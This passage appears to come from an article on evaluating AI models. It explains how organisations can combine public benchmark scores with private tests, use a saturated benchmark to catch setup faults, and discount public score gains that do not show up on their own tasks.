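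Public scores are less useful for making the final choice between models. eWeek found that neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 won every public test, and Epoch's tasks didn't distinguish them either. The public index had correctly placed both among the strongest models, but it couldn't show that neither would meet Epoch's standard.

Public results can also help an organisation judge whether its own findings are unusual. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has the highest success rate so far on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, at 15.8%. The tasks and model versions differ from those in Epoch's test, but leading models usually fell short of professional standards on whole assignments in both, which suggests that Epoch's findings aren't just the result of strict grading.

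When a strong model does badly on an easy private task, the cause may be the setup, such as a missing permission or a token limit like the one in Astra's experiment. A saturated benchmark can help find such faults. If other testers measured a model at 95% on GPQA Diamond, it should score close to that through the organisation's own connection and settings, and a score of 80% would mean something is wrong. The whole check uses only about as many tokens as one SWE-bench Verified task. It can't reveal a bad rubric or a missing file, because it tests only the connection and settings.

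Over time, an organisation can learn how far to trust public scores for its own work. Jarmak recommends measuring the gap between public and private results and discounting the next public score accordingly. If three models in a row each gained ten points on a public coding benchmark but did no better on the organisation's own tasks, a similar gain by a fourth would be a poor reason to switch to it.
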